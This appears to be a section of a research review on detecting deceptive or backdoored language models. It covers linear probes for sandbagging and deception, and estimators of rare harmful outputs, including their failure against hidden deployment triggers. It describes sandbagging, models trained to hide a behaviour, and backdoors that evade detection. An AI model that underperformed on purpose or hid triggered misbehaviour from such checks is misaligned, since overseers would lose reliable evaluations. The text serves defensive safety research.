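A probe for requests for help with an attack can rely on the text, because the request is visible in the prompt. Deception is harder to detect, because a deceptive response may look just like an honest one. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML machine learning conference, 2026) tested how much probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour. In some of the data, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning contained such text. Filtering it out lowered the AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.38.

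The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. A score of 0.51 is close to guessing, so the sandbagging probes had probably detected, in large part, text about underperforming, which a program that reads only the text could also have found. The models' activations may still encode sandbagging, because a probe that has learned to rely on giveaway text may miss an encoding that another probe could read.

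Perfect scores on new subjects do not rule out such shortcuts. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.000. But each subject had only 12 facts, and according to the paper, the probes may have detected the template used to produce the lies.

Training on more varied text can stop probes from relying on some shortcuts. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) traced the fragility of deception probes to narrow training data. Probes trained on several writing styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. Style is therefore unlikely to explain their success, but they could still depend on the text's content.

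A more direct check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this for a model that must decide when to intervene in a conversation. Among similar conversations, a probe on activations from before the model reasoned about the decision did little better than the text-only classifier. After the reasoning, the probe was nearly perfect. The earlier activations thus gave little sign of a decision beyond what the conversation revealed, and the later ones may largely have reflected what the model had just written.

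Giveaway text in the prompts cannot explain the success of the sleeper-agent probes, because the same method found no difference between those prompts in a model without the planted behaviour.

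## Estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample

Training a probe takes at least a few examples of a behaviour, and the rarest behaviours may have none. A developer may still need to know how likely an output is if it has never appeared in testing. If the output has probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which equals 5% when $pn$ is about 3. Zero cases in $n$ trials therefore give a 95% upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$.

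A million tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of three per million, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The tests would also almost certainly show no failures whether the true probability is $10^{-8}$ or $10^{-20}$, so a method needs more than a count of failures to tell these cases apart.

### Small transformers with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024) call this problem low probability estimation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they studied it in transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated eight kinds of random input, such as English words, fragments of Python code and strings of hexadecimal characters, and drew each token independently. The models always output their highest-scoring token, and the task was to estimate the share of inputs on which a model would output a given target token.

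To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method was limited to about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model. A token with a probability of $10^{-7}$ has less than a 1% chance of appearing in that many random samples.

### Searching for the inputs that matter

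Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, $q$, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, then

$$\Pr(\text{output } t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output and the last factor is 1 when the output is $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose one input in a million produces the target, and $q$ makes those inputs 100,000 times as likely. One sample in ten is then a hit, and each hit counts for 1/100,000, so the average is one in a million, as it should be.

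Wu and Hilton built $q$ in two ways. Position-by-position sampling uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score, and samples tokens with higher estimates more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens that matter, as when the target scores highly only if the last two tokens match. Random-walk sampling changes one token at a time and favours changes that raise the target's score given the rest of the input, so it can find such combinations.

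Both methods need to find inputs that produce the target. If the search fails, the estimate is zero.

### Recombining ordinary activations

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) can give a positive estimate without finding any such input. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations just before the output weights. Rescale them so that every direction has the same variance and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
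2. Find the shortest vector from the average activation to a point where the target token would score highest.
3. Split each recorded activation into the part along that vector, $a$, and everything else, $b$.
4. Combine the $a$ from every input with the $b$ from every input, and calculate the share of the $n^2$ combinations that produce the target.

Suppose the target requires both a favourable $a$ and a favourable $b$, and each occurs independently on one input in 1,000. The true probability is then one in a million. Among 65,536 inputs, about 66 have a favourable $a$ and about 66 have a favourable $b$, but probably none has both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 are hits, or one in a million.

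The gain disappears if the output depends on $a$ alone, because recombination cannot create a value of $a$ that never occurred. The estimate is wrong if $a$ and $b$ are not independent. If the favourable values never occur together, the true probability is zero, but QLD still gives one in a million. Rescaling removes correlations between directions, but they can still depend on each other in other ways.

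Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input. The constant guess represents ordinary sampling, which cannot distinguish between most targets because it returns zero for nearly all of them.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
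|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Position-by-position sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD on average at every model size. Random-walk sampling was clearly the best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling, so QLD's independence assumption was the main limit.

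Methods like QLD, which don't search for inputs, remain interesting because such a search can be hopeless. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces QLD's recombination with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. The method ranks activations by margin, the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The model outputs the target when the margin is above zero.

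Suppose one activation in ten has a margin above −10, one in ten of those has a margin above −8, and the same fraction passes each further threshold at −6, −4, −2 and 0. The probability of reaching zero is then

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1 = 10^{-6}$$

The fraction of activations that pass each threshold is easy to measure. Of the 2,000 starting activations, about 200 pass the first threshold. The method copies these survivors until there are 2,000 again, then moves each one at random so that the copies differ, rejecting any move that would take it back below the threshold. It repeats this at each threshold and multiplies the measured fractions to estimate the overall probability. If the samples at each step were independent, six steps with 12,000 samples in total would give an estimate accurate to within about 16%. Direct sampling would need about 37 million samples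 for the same accuracy.

Parulekar and Liu set each threshold so that about 40% of activations pass, so estimating a probability of $10^{-6}$ takes about 15 steps. At each step, the method attempts 900 moves for every activation. It took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

The random moves require a rule for how plausible each activation is. Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution to 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs. It has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and its rescaled coordinates are independent of each other. The method therefore estimates the output's probability under this fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability on real inputs. Some activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

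### Why the ranking depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's benchmark using two versions of an adjustable loss, one that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally and one that penalises underestimates much more. The second is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's loss, with a small constant that keeps it finite when an estimate is zero. The table gives averages over the eight kinds of input. Only numbers under the same version of the loss are comparable.

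| Method | Equal penalties: 1, 2 and 4 layers | Underestimates penalised more: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Position-by-position sampling | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Random-walk sampling | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 7.9, 2,020, 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |

With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. The tie is due to hexadecimal strings, without which the two-layer averages would be 19 for splitting and 52 for QLD. With a heavier penalty for underestimates, QLD was best at every model size.

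The ranking changes because the methods make different errors. The next table shows what single errors cost under each loss, ignoring the small constant.

| Estimate | Equal penalties | Underestimates penalised more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, but the measure in the right-hand column penalizes overestimates only lightly. The splitting estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more from target to target. A few very low ones make the average much worse, since one estimate that is 1,000 times too low counts as much as 168 that are 1,000 times too high. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest that a method that overestimates may be better for auditing catastrophic risks, while splitting suits uses in which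 false alarms cause serious problems.

The worst underestimates from splitting seem to come mainly from the fitted distribution. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal strings, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. When Parulekar and Liu used a normal distribution instead, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least that far off. The samples and the model were the same, so the estimates depended heavily on an assumption about activations that no sample had reached.

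Importance sampling ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but last in Parulekar and Liu's. It often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets, and the two studies treated these zeros differently. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other targets, which replaced zeros with a small positive number. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, because a developer facing an unknown risk would have no known probabilities for fitting such a curve. They also corrected an error in the QLD code that had made QLD's estimates less accurate.

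The measured probabilities of the rarest targets are uncertain. An output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would appear about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48% of its value. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD under equal penalties. Splitting's advantage was concentrated among the rarest remaining targets.

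### Forecasting from the most extreme queries

These experiments cover single tokens in very small models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude models to study how the risk grows when users send many more queries than a developer has tested. A deployed model usually samples its output at random, so even a query that gets a safe answer has some probability of getting a harmful one. They call this the query's elicitation probability.

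Let $Q(n)$ be the value such that only one query in $n$ has a higher elicitation probability. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that $\log(-\log Q(n))$ falls linearly with $\log n$. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its size, and if the line holds, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. It is then about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000, giving elicitation probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A behaviour that would almost never appear in a test of 1,000 queries could therefore become fairly easy to elicit with the worst query in 100,000.

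The risk can also be high without any especially bad query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The simpler method underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the forecasts from the top ten queries.

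Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would elicit the behaviour in more than half of its answers.

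The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The test queries came from the same distribution as the deployment queries, so the forecasts were not tested on changes in how users ask. Forecasts based on only ten values are also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

### Rare completions and random networks

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used methods from statistical physics to estimate how often a model gives an unusual completion to one fixed prompt. They studied TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, and measured how hard its completions were to read. Their method samples from a tilted distribution, in which harder completions are more likely:

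$$p_\lambda(x) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the reading difficulty of completion $x$, and a negative $\lambda$ favours difficult text. The method samples from this distribution by repeatedly cutting a completion at some point, having the model write a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the result according to the tilt. It combines samples from many values of $\lambda$ and reweights them to recover the original probabilities, as in importance sampling.

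With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, direct sampling produced few or no completions in the tails, while the tilted method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower. Many of the hardest completions repeated a syllable over and over, and the model assigned this repetition quite a high probability once it had begun. Some estimates in the tails still changed by nearly their own size when Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of sampling steps, so they trust only the order of magnitude there.

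Another approach avoids sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wilson Wu and colleagues for wide networks with random parameters and normally distributed inputs. It approximates the distribution of activations at each layer from the distribution at the previous layer, using quantities such as the mean, variance and skew. It can be more accurate than sampling, including for rare events, but only in untrained networks.

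### When a separate mechanism switches on

Extrapolating from ordinary activations works only if the rare output is an extreme case of ordinary variation. Suppose a target's score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model outputs the target when the score exceeds 7. The probability of that output is about $10^{-12}$, and a normal curve fitted to ordinary samples would give roughly the right answer.

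Suppose the network also has a unit that raises the score by 10 when the input is the 20-bit trigger from earlier and stays at zero otherwise. The trigger occurs about once in a million random 20-bit strings, so the true probability of the output is now about $10^{-6}$. But a sample of 65,536 strings has a 94% chance of missing the trigger. If it does, the fitted curve is the same as before, and its estimate is too low by a factor of about 700,000.

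QLD fails in the same way. If the unit is zero in every sample, it is also zero in every recombination of those samples. Multilevel splitting within activation space has this problem too, because the fitted distribution has almost no spread in any direction where the samples didn't vary.

An estimator may fail even when the rare output uses a direction that is also active on ordinary inputs. In the Gaperon models, a probe in the final layer responded to triggered prompts as it did to ordinary French, although the trigger had acted through a separate signal in earlier layers. A final-layer estimator could learn from ordinary text which activations produce French, but samples without the trigger would not show how often the trigger occurs. Extrapolation also requires ordinary inputs that bring the model partway to the rare output.

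QLD did better than a constant guess on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, so ordinary variation contains some information about rare tokens. But nobody had trained those models to produce the target tokens in response to a trigger.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are open to the same objection, even though they do not use activations. If one query in 100,000 contains a trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it. If the test misses it, the ten most extreme queries show only how the model behaves without the trigger, and sampling more answers to them does not help.

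Unlike extrapolation, importance sampling runs the model on real inputs and counts only real hits, so a separate mechanism does not bias it in principle. But the search still has to find the trigger. A unit that is zero on nearly all inputs also has zero gradient there, so the search has no direction to follow and will probably return an estimate of zero. The tilted sampling used by Dorman and colleagues has a similar difficulty, since they note that when a property is almost always absent, the method needs a smoothly varying substitute that correlates with it. The method also keeps the prompt fixed, so it would miss a trigger that appears only in other prompts.

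Analytic estimates could avoid both problems because they are calculated from the network's parameters, which include the weights of a trigger unit even when no sample activates it. No one knows whether such calculations can work in trained language models.

The objection matters most for detecting a model that behaves well in training and misbehaves only when its input shows signs of deployment, which is one of the uses Wu and Hilton propose. That model could well rely on a separate mechanism that ordinary inputs never activate. To detect such a model, Wu and Hilton would choose a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. None of these studies tested its method on a planted trigger of known frequency, and small transformers like those in the benchmark would be convenient for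 such a test.
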